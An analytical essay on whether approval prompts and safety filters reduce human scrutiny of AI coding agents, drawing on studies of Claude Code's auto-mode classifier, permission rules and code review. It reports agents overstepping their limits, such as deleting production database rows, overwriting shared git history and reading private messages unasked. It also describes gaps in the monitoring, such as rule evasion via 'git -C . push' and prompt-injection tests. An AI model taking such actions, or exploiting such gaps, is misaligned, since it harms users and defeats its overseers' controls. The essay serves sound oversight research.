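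That experiment was also a weak test of the budget. If clicking through 14 notices had used up people's general willingness to bother with security, they should have become more careless with all four browser messages, but they did so only with the two that looked like the notices. However, 14 clicks take little effort, and a real budget might take weeks to run out. The hospital data on drug alerts and reminders showed no sign of a shared budget either.

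A compliance budget also limits users' willingness to comply, not their attention, so using it up wouldn't strictly be crowding out. Rest would do less to restore willingness than attention, because the developer might still resent the filter the next morning. Irritation may matter too. Indiana University summarises research in which users who felt more irritated than afraid tended to reject a security notification's advice. The notification itself provoked those feelings, so it is a guess that irritation with a filter would carry over to an agent's prompts.

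### Warnings that people heed

In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome users saw in ordinary browsing. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords) and a quarter of Chrome's. The paper concludes that security warnings can be effective in practice. These results suggest that people don't have a small, shared supply of patience for security messages, since years of pop-ups should have used it up by then.

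Users were less careful about SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm that a connection is secure. They continued past 33% of these in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Both browsers were warning about the same kind of problem, so something other than general weariness with warnings must explain much of the difference. The design of the warning is an obvious candidate, but the two browsers may also have attracted different users. According to Threatpost, the data is from May and June 2013, so these percentages shouldn't be taken as current rates.

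Laboratory results from the same period look much worse. In *Don't work. Can't work?* (2012), Krol, Moroz and Sasse asked 120 people to try out an online tool and showed them a warning when they went to download a PDF. Everyone noticed it, but 81.7% downloaded the file anyway. The researchers blamed frequent exposure and false alarms. Vance and colleagues report that 56% of the people who ignored the warning later gave their daily exposure to warnings as the reason. This is some support for the idea that exposure to some messages affects how people respond to others, but people may give whatever explanation sounds sensible afterwards. Participants may also have trusted the researchers not to give them a dangerous file, which would make them less careful in the laboratory than at home.

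Since everyone in Krol's study saw the warning, inattention can't be the whole explanation. Most people read or at least noticed it, and decided it was probably wrong. Firefox's malware warnings were apparently more credible, and most users turned back. An approval prompt is at a disadvantage because a browser shows a phishing warning when it has evidence against a particular site, whereas an agent in Claude Code's Manual mode asks permission for most commands whether or not anything seems wrong.

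The browser data are evidence against the view that people ignore security messages regardless of quality, but they don't settle the crowding-out claim. Akhawe and Felt didn't assign some users more warnings than others, so a user who heeded nine out of ten phishing warnings might have heeded even more with fewer interruptions elsewhere. They evidently thought quantity still mattered, since they advised designers to limit the number of warnings, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*.

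## Approval prompts in Claude Code

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people notice a dangerous command among Claude Code's routine approval prompts. The experiment measured scrutiny of an agent's actions directly, unlike the studies of nurses and browser users. It covers only approval friction, because the researchers didn't vary how many of the testers' requests a filter blocked.

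### From prompts to a classifier

When Claude Code asks for permission in Manual mode, the user can also tell it to stop asking about similar actions, which creates an allow-rule. The prompt often gives the user little information to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs across the industry and finds that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so a user could read the prompt carefully and still not know whether the command was safe.

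Auto mode passes most of these decisions to a classifier. It first appeared as a preview in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and became generally available in July. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the order in which Claude Code decides about each action:

1. The user's own rules apply first, except that Claude Code sets aside allow-rules broad enough to run almost any code.
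2. File reads, and edits to most files in the working directory, go ahead without review.
3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most commands and network access.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns of the block and looks for another way.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the prompts return.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. The second reasons step by step about whatever the first has flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of overreach that the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%, on a set of 52 real cases.

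In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as consent to overwrite the history of shared code.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. To protect it from manipulation, it isn't shown the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or the files and web pages the agent reads, which could contain hostile instructions. As a result, it can miss a dangerous action. The developer's command to rebuild the test database was dangerous only because a settings file pointed to the live one, and the classifier wouldn't see the contents of a file that the agent had only read. The fix that merged O'Brien's account with OBrien's would skip the classifier altogether, because it was an ordinary edit in the working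 directory. Auto mode therefore takes over the user's review of actions, but somebody still has to review the code.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and on 22 October it announced the same change for most of its apps. According to a later version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode from Claude Code 2.1.283, and this default is no longer limited to certain plans. Many users now see routine approval prompts only if they choose to.

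### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment behind this decision. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

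Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands.

The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers rejected six that auto mode allowed. The remaining cells of this table follow by subtraction:

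| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed every command in addition to auto mode, the share caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6% (943 commands). A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If the testers' successes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They caught six, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too.

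This very small gain depends on how carefully these testers reviewed. A reviewer who caught half of those 116 commands would have raised the combined rate to 94.5%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in the earlier test, so it probably didn't score well just by blocking almost everything. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers blocked harmless actions, so their low score could mean that they had trouble telling harmful actions from harmless ones, that they were reluctant to block actions, or both.

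Anthropic was testing its own product, and its article doesn't list the dangerous commands. Auto mode missed 11% of them, compared with 17% of the 52 earlier cases of real overreach. Those cases may have been more ambiguous, but there are too few of them for a firm comparison. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points to the 11% that auto mode would have let through and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. Even so, only a very large error in the classifier's score could close a gap of 75 percentage points.

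### How much of the failure was fatigue?

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This drop of about 70%, from an already low rate, is consistent with approval fatigue. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

But testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands before the session could tire them. If all 1,053 testers had kept to that early rate, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. The extra 36 are only 4% of the 910 that testers approved. Even after 50 prompts, when about 95% of dangerous commands got through, 83% would have got through at the early rate. Fatigue therefore explains much less of the failure than whatever made testers miss commands from the start, which may have been inattention.

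A tester might also approve a dangerous command early on for other reasons. The project belonged to someone else and the environment existed only for the study, so testers could reasonably think that nothing valuable was at risk. Some may have read the command and not understood it. Dangerous commands were also rare, so the low-prevalence effect could have applied from the start. In the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, students rejected 87% of risky apps at first, when they knew exactly what to look for and believed they could lose course credit. The tasks were very different, but the comparison suggests that 17% isn't a fixed limit on human attention.

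Some testers may also have been clicking automatically from the first minute because they had already approved thousands of harmless prompts at work, much as experienced nurses responded more slowly to alarms than new ones. If so, approval friction would have caused more of the failure than the decline within a session suggests, but an hour's rest wouldn't help much because the habit would have formed over months. Anthropic could check this by comparing testers who had used coding agents before with those who hadn't.

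The decline is also uncertain because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the timing, and testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts. If half the testers caught 30% of dangerous commands and the other half caught 4%, the average at the start would be 17%. If almost everyone who reached 50 prompts came from the second group, the rate would drop to about 5% without anyone getting tired. Long sessions may also involve harder tasks or agents that have got stuck, and testers may want to finish. The vigilance decrement could produce the same pattern.

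Because the detection rate started at 17%, a filter could lower it by at most 17 percentage points, no matter how many blocked requests the user had to rewrite.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. It sees the high rate as a sign that many people click reflexively, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. Like the doctors' override rates, the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people review. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%, so users who reject 3% would be rejecting far more than safety requires. They probably reject many commands because they want the agent to do something else. The rise from 93% could mean that users have become less careful or that agents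 now propose better commands.

Users describe themselves as more careful than testers were in the experiment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which is hard to reconcile with testers approving 86% of clearly dangerous commands. The two groups differ, but people also tend to overstate their own diligence.

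Developers who approve prompts carelessly don't seem to be careless in general. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to often approve something without close review (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both their awareness of problems and their approval habits.

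Claude Code users also treat plans very differently from commands, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This suggests that most users haven't simply become unwilling to object. A plan gives them much more to disagree with than a one-line command does, because it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and they can compare that with what they wanted.

The plan figure is weaker evidence against fatigue than it looks, because users normally see a plan before the agent starts editing, when they have seen few prompts. It also doesn't measure how well people spot danger. To reject a plan, the user picks "No, keep planning" and tells the agent what to change, so many rejections are probably requests for a different feature or a simpler approach.

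People can engage with an agent's proposals and still let the agent decide. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) describes a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with a coding agent and recommended a policy. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, but a specialist's good reasons for approving a plan may have come from the agent.

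### Broad rules and bypass mode

As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active Claude Code terminal users had written an allow-rule, which lets Claude Code run matching shell commands without asking, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also found that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as one covering all Python commands. These could be shares of all active users or only of those who had written rules, so between about 24% and 48% of active users had a rule that allowed almost any command.

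Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode, which removes nearly all prompts and safety checks, or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. These choices differ greatly, since a user who stops prompts for one harmless command gives up almost no oversight. The 25% of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode are a clearer sign of reduced oversight, though some presumably ran in isolated containers, where Anthropic considers the mode appropriate.

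Some users switch oversight off to avoid the prompts. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who sometimes went straight to bypass mode and complained that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, while uninformative prompts contributed to 31. According to the paper, users chose automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The reports can't show how dangerous automatic approval is, because nobody counted the sessions in which it caused no trouble.

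Turning off approval prompts reduces safety more for users who had been reviewing commands carefully. Users who reviewed like Anthropic's testers lose a 13.6% chance of catching each dangerous command, and a user who would have caught 60% loses much more. Perhaps the least careful users turn the prompts off first, since 22.4% of the practitioners in the survey wanted the agent to ask each time rather than have blanket permission. No study has measured how well people checked commands before they turned the prompts off.

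This is good evidence that approval friction can undermine the safeguard that causes it, but much weaker evidence about request friction. If the filter keeps blocking a developer's harmless request, allowing every Python command won't fix that, although she might allow them all anyway out of general irritation.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. Between May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

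These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of using either mode. If the safety systems had flagged 1,000 out of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 out of 100,000 auto mode sessions, the same percentages would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions. Auto mode would look safer in Anthropic's comparison even though slightly more of its sessions were harmful. Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers needed to rule this out.

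Users also choose the mode to suit the task. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, who leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks those actions by hand. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, even if their users review more carefully. The experiment avoids this problem because testers and auto mode judged the same commands.

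Prompt injection is a separate problem, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an agent that reads it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 such scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of that result. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built harder attacks to find auto mode's weaknesses. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Willison also doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from running an innocent-looking package that secretly sends data to an attacker.

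### Does auto mode push people out of the loop?

Mitchell and colleagues would object that a user who no longer approves actions loses the ability to oversee them. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of the "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Someone who hasn't looked at a command for weeks may not recognise a dangerous one when the classifier passes it to them for approval. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that companies may train agents on users' approvals, so careless approvals could teach agents to produce work that merely looks acceptable.

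The obvious reply is that people in the experiment approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so they were already providing little oversight, and their approvals make poor training data. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks for matters that need no human judgement, so that people can focus on decisions that do. They disagree with Anthropic mainly about whether a machine should supplement human reviewers or replace them.

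So whether auto mode improves oversight overall depends on what people do with the attention it frees. Accounts from Anthropic's customers are mixed. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when necessary, and one agent worked from ten at night until five in the morning. A manager at Garner Health said that employees "don’t have to monitor their agents for hours on end anymore". In these cases, at least some of the freed attention went to running more agents or to other work. Kunsman checks production work by hand, which is closer to what Mitchell and colleagues want. Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, so they may not be typical.

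The broader evidence is mixed too. Wu and colleagues cite records of millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that some people replace prompts with monitoring. But in Wu and colleagues' own survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't compensate with more safeguards. The survey result matters more than the detection rates for judging whether prompts crowd out scrutiny, because if people don't use the time they save on prompts to scrutinize the agent, the prompts weren't displacing much scrutiny.

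Keeping people involved through occasional prompts is difficult. If an agent took 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, the classifier would block about 83 dangerous actions and 400 harmless ones at the rates from Anthropic's earlier tests. A user who reviewed only the blocked actions would find that about one in six was dangerous, which should keep her alert. But she could only release actions that the classifier had stopped. She would release some harmless ones, and if she approved as freely as the testers did, she would also release most of the dangerous ones. The prompts that return after repeated blocks carry this risk.

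To catch dangerous actions that the classifier misses, she would have to review actions that it allows. Those most likely to be dangerous are the ones that its first stage flags and its second stage clears. She would have about 8,100 of these to review, and roughly ten, or about one in 800, would be dangerous. That rate is only slightly higher than the one in 1,000 she would find if she reviewed every action.

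Mitchell and colleagues also favour planting known errors in an agent's work and responding to missed errors with a break, a change of reviewer or retraining. Anthropic did the planting once, in its experiment with testers. Companies could also ask users to decide in advance which kinds of action need a prompt, as some of the 113 people in another experiment did.

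## An experiment with fewer permission prompts

If approval prompts use up attention that people would otherwise spend on scrutiny, people who see fewer prompts should block more of an agent's overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) compared people who supervised the same agent. Those who wrote their own permission rules saw about 40% fewer prompts than those who approved every action, but they also blocked less overreach. The experiment is relevant to the second part of the crowding-out claim, but only for approval friction, because no filter blocked anyone's requests.

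### One simulated day under three designs

Yan recruited US residents who didn't work in the software industry and analysed results from 113 of them. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and travel planning. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were part of the task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport, buying travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, posting publicly about the trip, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading the user's bank transactions, and reading the user's private messages.

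Participants used one of three designs:

- **Approving every action.** The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review.** An AI model had judged the actions beforehand. It let eight through and left ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **User-written rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, ran automatically.

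| | Approving every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

In Yan's adjusted comparison, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The agent completed most of the required actions under all three designs.

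Yan at first assigned participants at random, but later recruited more only for the rules group. Among the randomised participants, the gap between writing rules and approving every action was 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2), so the extra recruits don't explain the result. However, only 16 people in that analysis had written rules.

### Did fewer prompts free any attention?

If extra prompts simply crowded out attention, we would expect the opposite result, because people with fewer prompts would have more attention for each one. Automated review is a cleaner test of this than the rules are, because its users wrote no rules and saw prompts for all seven cases of overreach, as did the group that had to approve each action. Users of automated review had eight fewer prompts to answer, and 70% of their prompts concerned overreach, compared with 39% for the other group. They approved 46% of the overreach,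 slightly more than the other group's 40%. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that removing the easy prompts made people stricter.

People with automated review spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 for people who approved every action, perhaps only because they had fewer easy decisions. If the people who approved every action spent three seconds on each of the eight easy ones, they spent about 12 seconds on each of the others, the same as people with automated review.

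If the automated reviewer had blocked the ten actions it was unsure about, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three required actions, including the airport ride. When people decided instead, they allowed most of those required actions but also almost half of the overreach.

Writing rules saved little time. Participants who wrote rules spent an average of about 31 seconds on them and 98 seconds answering prompts, so they finished 13 seconds sooner than people who approved every action. The interval for the adjusted difference runs from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan expects the savings to grow with longer use, since people write their rules only once.

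### Most rules postponed the decision

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Each participant was spared about seven prompts, but five of those were for actions that ran automatically for everyone in the group, so participants' own choices removed only about two.

The 35 people in this group faced 245 cases of overreach between them. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The remaining 199 led to a prompt, and participants denied 66 and approved 133. Those 133 approvals accounted for most of the 148 cases that went ahead.

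The rules themselves did little harm. If these participants had answered their prompts as strictly as the group that was asked about every action, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group did. Instead, they approved two thirds of the overreach they saw, and they were more lenient on all seven actions. For example, 74% of those asked let the agent read private messages, compared with 35% of the group that was asked about every action.

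Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport. "Ask" is harder to justify for private information, where "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach and nothing the user needed. 23 of the 35 still chose "ask", but participants didn't know what the agent was going to do.

Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, but a participant could notice that nobody had asked for a $12 insurance policy and still be happy to have it. Under every design, more than 80% of the people asked let the agent call the airport. Blocking rates therefore reflect both how carefully participants checked the actions and what they wanted. Participants also changed their minds, approving when prompted 24 of the 56 cases of overreach that they had earlier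 said the assistant should never carry out.

### Why crowding out remains possible

The experiment doesn't refute the crowding-out claim, because the three designs differed in more than the number of prompts. People who wrote rules had an extra task before they started, chose which kinds of action would produce a prompt, and watched some actions run without a prompt. Yan couldn't determine which of these differences made them more lenient.

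People who had written rules may have felt already protected. When their own rule triggered a prompt, they may have taken it as a sign that the system was working and looked less closely at the action. This explanation has little support so far. Participants felt similarly in control under all three designs, and none of their ratings differed reliably between the rules and the other designs. But Yan asked about control, effort and understanding, not about how safe people felt. A better test would give some participants rules that someone else had written, so that they saw the same prompts without having made the rules.

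Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone. The session took about 11 minutes, and the people who approved every action spent less than two and a half minutes deciding. Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, and they rejected the smallest share after 50 or more prompts. If fatigue begins only after dozens of prompts, cutting prompts from 18 to 10 could have no effect, while cutting them from 200 to 100 could help a lot.

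Yan's participants also had no work of their own to do, so they could only use the time saved on prompts to finish sooner. A developer might instead use that time to read her agent's code.

### When each prompt shows more

Another experiment kept the number of prompts constant and changed what they showed. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe actions looked harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send a report to the auditor, an approved recipient, but it built the report from the raw invoices.

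| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance, but most of the improvement came from adding information. Participants also approved slightly fewer safe actions as the prompts became more detailed, from 92% with the first design to 86% with the last.

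In short sessions like these, the content of a prompt seems to matter more than the number of prompts. People took twice as long when the prompt gave them something useful to read, so their attention wasn't a fixed amount. However, the most informative prompts took about 17 seconds longer than the simplest, which adds up to 28 minutes over 100 prompts. They would be practical only if the user saw few of them.

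### Rules in real coding tools

Claude Code has the same three kinds of rule as Yan's experiment, but they apply to particular tools and commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, it checks "deny" rules first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, and applies the first one that matches. If the developer with the shop denies every command that begins with "aws", she can't make an exception for one that only lists files. An "ask" rule for a particular command still produces a prompt in auto mode, so she can keep control of a few risky commands without having to approve all the others.

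These rules match the text of a command, not its effect. A rule against "git push" doesn't catch "git -C . push", which does the same thing. A rule against commands that name the live database wouldn't have saved the developer's data either, because the dangerous command referred to the database only through a settings file.

Developers can also write rules in ordinary language in a file called CLAUDE.md. The model reads these rules as instructions, but the software doesn't enforce them. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files. Built-in controls could enforce only about 4% to 16% of the security rules Yan's method found, depending on how closely a control had to match a rule. For example, a permission rule can block the command in "Do not run rails credentials", but no built-in control can check the contents of a commit to enforce "Never commit secrets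 or tokens".

The file doesn't show the developer which of her rules the software could enforce. If writing rules does make people feel protected, that feeling would be most misleading with these files. She might check less carefully for leaked passwords because she has told the agent never to commit them. But Yan counted rules and controls, and didn't measure how carefully the people who wrote the rules reviewed their agents' work.

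People may be more willing to grant a lasting permission if they can limit it with a narrow rule. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, tested a system that offers such rules when a prompt appears, for example to allow searches only within one project folder. With it, the 16 participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered everything a tool could do. Before the study, 13 of them had said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, so some may have accepted the narrow rules for the same reason. A narrow rule accepted this way does less damage than a broad one, because the agent has to ask again when it goes beyond the rule.

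Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions containing 291 actions that went beyond what the user had approved. Blanket permission for a tool let all 291 through, while their system caught 278. They didn't test whether people with fewer prompts examined the remaining ones more carefully, which is what the crowding-out claim predicts.

### Time pressure, trust and stakes

Yan's participants had no deadline and no real money or data at risk. The software practitioners who spoke to Salerno and colleagues face both, and they say this affects how closely they oversee agents. In the survey, 70.1% said they oversee an agent more closely when the work is important or risky, and 30.8% said they are more careful with permission requests at work than on personal projects.

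Time pressure reduces oversight. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything". Another often approves requests without much thought when in a rush. These accounts support the idea that friction reduces oversight by taking up time, at least when a deadline is close.

Trust also reduces scrutiny, even without friction. Almost a third of respondents (31.8%) said they watch less closely once an agent has proved reliable. This can be a sensible use of limited time if the agent is reliable at that kind of work. Trust also complicates comparisons of heavy and light users, because people who have answered more prompts have usually had more time to learn to trust the agent.

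Salerno and colleagues don't report how many people approve requests out of fatigue alone. The closest figure is that 42.1% of respondents sometimes reduce or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload. That figure combines three causes and is about reviewing reasoning, not permission requests. A quarter (25.2%) said their attention to permissions was limited or had declined over time, which could be due to fatigue, habituation or growing trust.

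Many practitioners do most of their checking after the agent has finished. Just over half (52.3%) said they review the result at that point, which could catch mistakes they approved along the way. But the interviewee with the three-hour deadline only tested the finished code before shipping it, and that test would miss a silent defect.

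## Catching hidden errors in an agent's finished code

A silent defect passes the visible checks, so a user can find it only by reading the code or thinking of a test that nobody has run. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people find such defects. Their experiment shows how closely people scrutinize finished work when nothing interrupts them, and it offers some evidence on whether that scrutiny depends on time. It can't test crowding out directly, because no filter blocked anyone's requests.

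### Six tasks and a missing refund

The 36 participants all knew at least basic Python, and most rated themselves intermediate. Each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a hidden error for another and code that visibly failed for the third, in an order that varied between participants. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it. The researchers had warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

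In the billing task, the agent had to work out each member's total from a list of charges. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it and cancelled charges don't count. The defective code ignored refunds as well as cancelled charges. If a member paid $50 and got $50 back, the total should be zero, but the code would make it $50. A test with a cancelled charge would miss the error because the code would give the right answer. To find it, the participant had to test a charge together with a refund, or notice that no line of the code subtracted anything. When the billing code failed visibly, it returned an empty result, and a comment alongside the failed checks pointed out the problem.

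Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate varied enormously between tasks:

| What the code did wrong | Fixed | Average time on task |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 minutes |
| Separated tags that differed only in capital letters | 6 of 12 | 10.1 minutes |
| Kept the wrong request when someone joined a waiting list twice | 5 of 11 | 6.4 minutes |
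| Kept a machine's first status report instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 minutes |
| Dropped people from their second class of the day | 3 of 12 | 7.3 minutes |
| Merged back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Anthropic's testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so people seem to scrutinize finished code more closely than commands they are asked to approve. Friction could therefore reduce scrutiny more during code review. The comparison is loose because the participants reviewing code had nothing else to do and knew that the checks were incomplete.

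### How the other 43 got through

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the agent's work beyond what the researchers required. But in 23 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, the extra checking was general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In another six, participants relied on the required checks alone. One explained that when the tests and checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

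In the remaining 14 cases, participants came closer. In five, they tested a plausible but different risk. In another five, they produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

A distracted developer could fail at any of these points. She might not think to test a refund, or might glance at a wrong total and move on. But a developer who doesn't know which test to run will miss the defect however attentive she is. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

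### Confident and wrong

Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defective solutions they handed over (79%). Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Seeing their results after the first round didn't make their confidence noticeably more accurate in the second.

Kaufman and Murali (2026) report a similar result in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which state what should be true when a program runs. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If each judgement was a choice between right and wrong, that gives a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.6. Explanations in ordinary language didn't help overall.

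A developer probably wouldn't notice if a filter made her less careful, so a survey asking users whether blocked requests affect their reviewing would be poor evidence either way. Asking how thoroughly they had checked a particular piece of work might be more useful. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, out of 5, for the one they fixed. However, they gave these ratings after the task, so finding the defect may have raised their ratings.

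*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people who program with AI, has the same weakness. Only 25% said they read every line of generated code before running it. Those who read more carefully reported accepting buggy code less often (a correlation of −0.53), but these reports may be inaccurate because careless readers may never learn about some of the bugs they accepted, and careful readers may remember more of theirs.

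### Do lost minutes cost detection?

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The relationship stayed strong when the researchers controlled for the round, the task's position and repeated observations of the same people. This fits the claim that friction reduces scrutiny by using up time. If developers who find the missing refund spend only five minutes more than those who don't, losing ten minutes to a filter could make them much less likely to find it.

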